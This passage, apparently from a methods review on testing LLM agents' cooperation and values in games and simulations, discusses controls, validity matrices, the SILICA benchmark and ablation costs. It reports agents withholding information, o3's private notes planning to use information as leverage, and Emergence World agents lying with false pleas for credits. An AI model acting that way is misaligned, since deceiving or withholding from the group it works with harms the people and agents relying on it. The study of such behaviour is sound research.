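Researchers could remove the conflict of interest from the game by paying every agent the group's average earnings. Each token an agent takes then earns it 0.2 points, and each token it leaves earns it 0.4, so even a completely selfish agent should leave them all. If agents leave 30% of their tokens in the ordinary game and 90% when they share the earnings, most of the taking in the ordinary game is probably a response to the conflict of interest. If they leave 30% in both, their taking in the ordinary game isn't evidence of selfishness.

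Yadav and colleagues used a related method to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In their simulation, ten agents had 20 rounds to complete tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information carried no penalty, and every agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise the group's revenue. In one variation, the program made all the necessary requests, so the agents only had to answer them. In another, the program answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for information and submit their work. The table shows output as a share of what a perfect group achieved.

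| Model | Ordinary version | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly in the ordinary version, for different reasons. o3 could do the work but often failed to share information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information but was poor at asking for it or using it. o3's private notes support this reading, since 39% of them contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage.

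The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. The model answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary version, but its output fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to withholding, but the automatic requests may also have overwhelmed the agents. A control that isolates one part of a task can also change the task's difficulty, so researchers should check the logs for this.

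The number of runs also matters. Liu and colleagues ran each setting three times, and for one model the standard deviation between runs reached 24 percentage points when agents had a long memory. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 60 points in each direction. It would take about 25 runs to narrow this to 10 points in each direction.

### Separating a value from an effect of the test

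Two tests can also give similar results for a reason unrelated to the model's values. A model that tends to choose moderate numbers will look moderately generous in a dictator game and moderately patient in a game about saving. To detect this, researchers can measure several traits with several methods and compare all the correlations. Psychologists call the table of these correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

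Suppose researchers measure two traits, concern for others and patience, each in a one-shot game and in a simulation. They measure concern by how much an agent gives in the dictator game and how much it limits its fishing at a shared lake. They measure patience by whether the agent chooses a small payment now or a larger one later, and by how much it limits its fishing at a lake it has to itself. The correlations below are invented to show two possible results.

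| Pair of measures | If the tests measure the traits | If the tests mostly measure reactions to the format |
|---|---|---|
| Concern in the game and in the simulation | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Patience in the game and in the simulation | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Concern and patience, both in games | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Concern and patience, both in simulations | 0.1 | 0.6 |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls the two requirements convergent validity (measures of the same trait should agree) and discriminant validity (measures of different traits should not agree too much). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies the same idea to language models and treats a score that changes with the method as a sign that the method affects the result.

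The pattern may be less clear in practice. Restraint at both lakes requires arithmetic, so more capable models could score higher on both measures even if concern and patience were unrelated. Adding an arithmetic test to the table would help detect this. Concern and patience might also actually be related, in which case a correlation between them would not be an error.

The person or program that scores the tests can also create false agreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* correlates models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. It relies mainly on human raters because language model judges may share biases with the models they rate, and its judge models do not rate models from their own provider. Researchers who use one language model to score both a game and a simulation should take similar precautions.

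A table like this needs many models, because noise and small samples can make each correlation unreliable. With eight models, a true correlation of 0.6 would usually not be statistically significant, even if both measures were perfectly reliable.

### SILICA's procedure for grading claims

Bin Tareaf's benchmark, SILICA, offers a procedure for deciding how much to conclude from a result. The procedure applies the changes in presentation, content and payoffs described earlier, one at a time, to a standard version of each of five games.

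SILICA then places each claim in one of three tiers:

- An exploratory claim holds for at least one model under the standard set-up.
- A robust claim also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the variations, in at least three families of models, and does not reverse when the payoffs change.
- A transferable claim also matches the human result closely, and the logs are consistent with the mechanism found in people.

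No finding reached the highest tier. Only the claim that groups form a shared naming convention counted as robust, and it held in three families, the minimum for that tier. Bin Tareaf had published his analysis plan about three hours before the first run, but it did not include the tiers. Setting such thresholds in advance would make the evidence stronger.

The highest tier is designed for simulations of people, which is only one purpose of these tests. To study an agent's own values, researchers could instead require a claim to hold in both a game and a simulation. They would also have to extend the benchmark, because none of its games has a resource that agents can use up.

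Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are relevant to a claim from changes that are not. If agents show restraint only when they can talk, researchers can still claim that they show restraint in groups that communicate. But restraint that appears only when the instructions are in prose depends on the implementation and is poor evidence of a value. Researchers should decide which changes are relevant before they see the results.

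Even a thorough audit can miss an important feature. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that groups agreed without any negotiation, and he added the shuffled lists of names only after reading the logs.

### Expense, interactions and unexpected behaviour

The token design would be expensive. Eight models, five versions, two payment rules and 30 runs of each combination make 2,400 runs. In SILICA, Bin Tareaf completed 9,115 runs on one consumer graphics card, so that many runs are possible with small models. But his largest model had 32 billion parameters, and runs with the most capable commercial models cost much more.

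Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can match the audit to the claim. Someone looking for a hypothesis can check a few features and report which ones they left out, while someone advising on policy needs to check many more. This is reasonable, but strong claims still require a large audit. A small exploratory study would not be enough for a company that wants to predict which model will treat other agents better after deployment.

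The features may also interact. Suppose that agents with neither memory nor communication leave 40% of their tokens, while agents with memory alone leave 20%, those with communication alone leave 40%, and those with both leave 70%. Memory then seems to reduce restraint by 20 points if researchers add it first, but to increase restraint by 30 points if they add it after communication. Liu and colleagues found such an interaction between memory and reasoning, with longer memories often doing less damage when agents did not reason before choosing.

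Testing every combination would reveal such interactions. In the token design, memory and a changing resource make sense only in a repeated game, so there are ten combinations and 4,800 runs. Running each combination only once would save money, but it would then be hard to distinguish an interaction between features from ordinary variation between runs. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) used single runs for preliminary tests of every combination of four communication features in a group of 20 agents that shared a resource.

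The most serious objection to a controlled design is that it gives up the open-endedness that makes simulations attractive. Agents in the token game can't invent new ways to harm the others, whereas agents in Emergence World did so by making false pleas for credits.

Researchers can instead start with the full simulation and remove features until the behaviour stops. In Emergence World, they could remove the agents' diaries in one set of runs, their ability to give each other credits in another, and the threat of death in a third. This would be slow, because the lies began only after nine days and each version would need many runs. They could then build a smaller game with only the features the behaviour depends on, and use it to test many more models.
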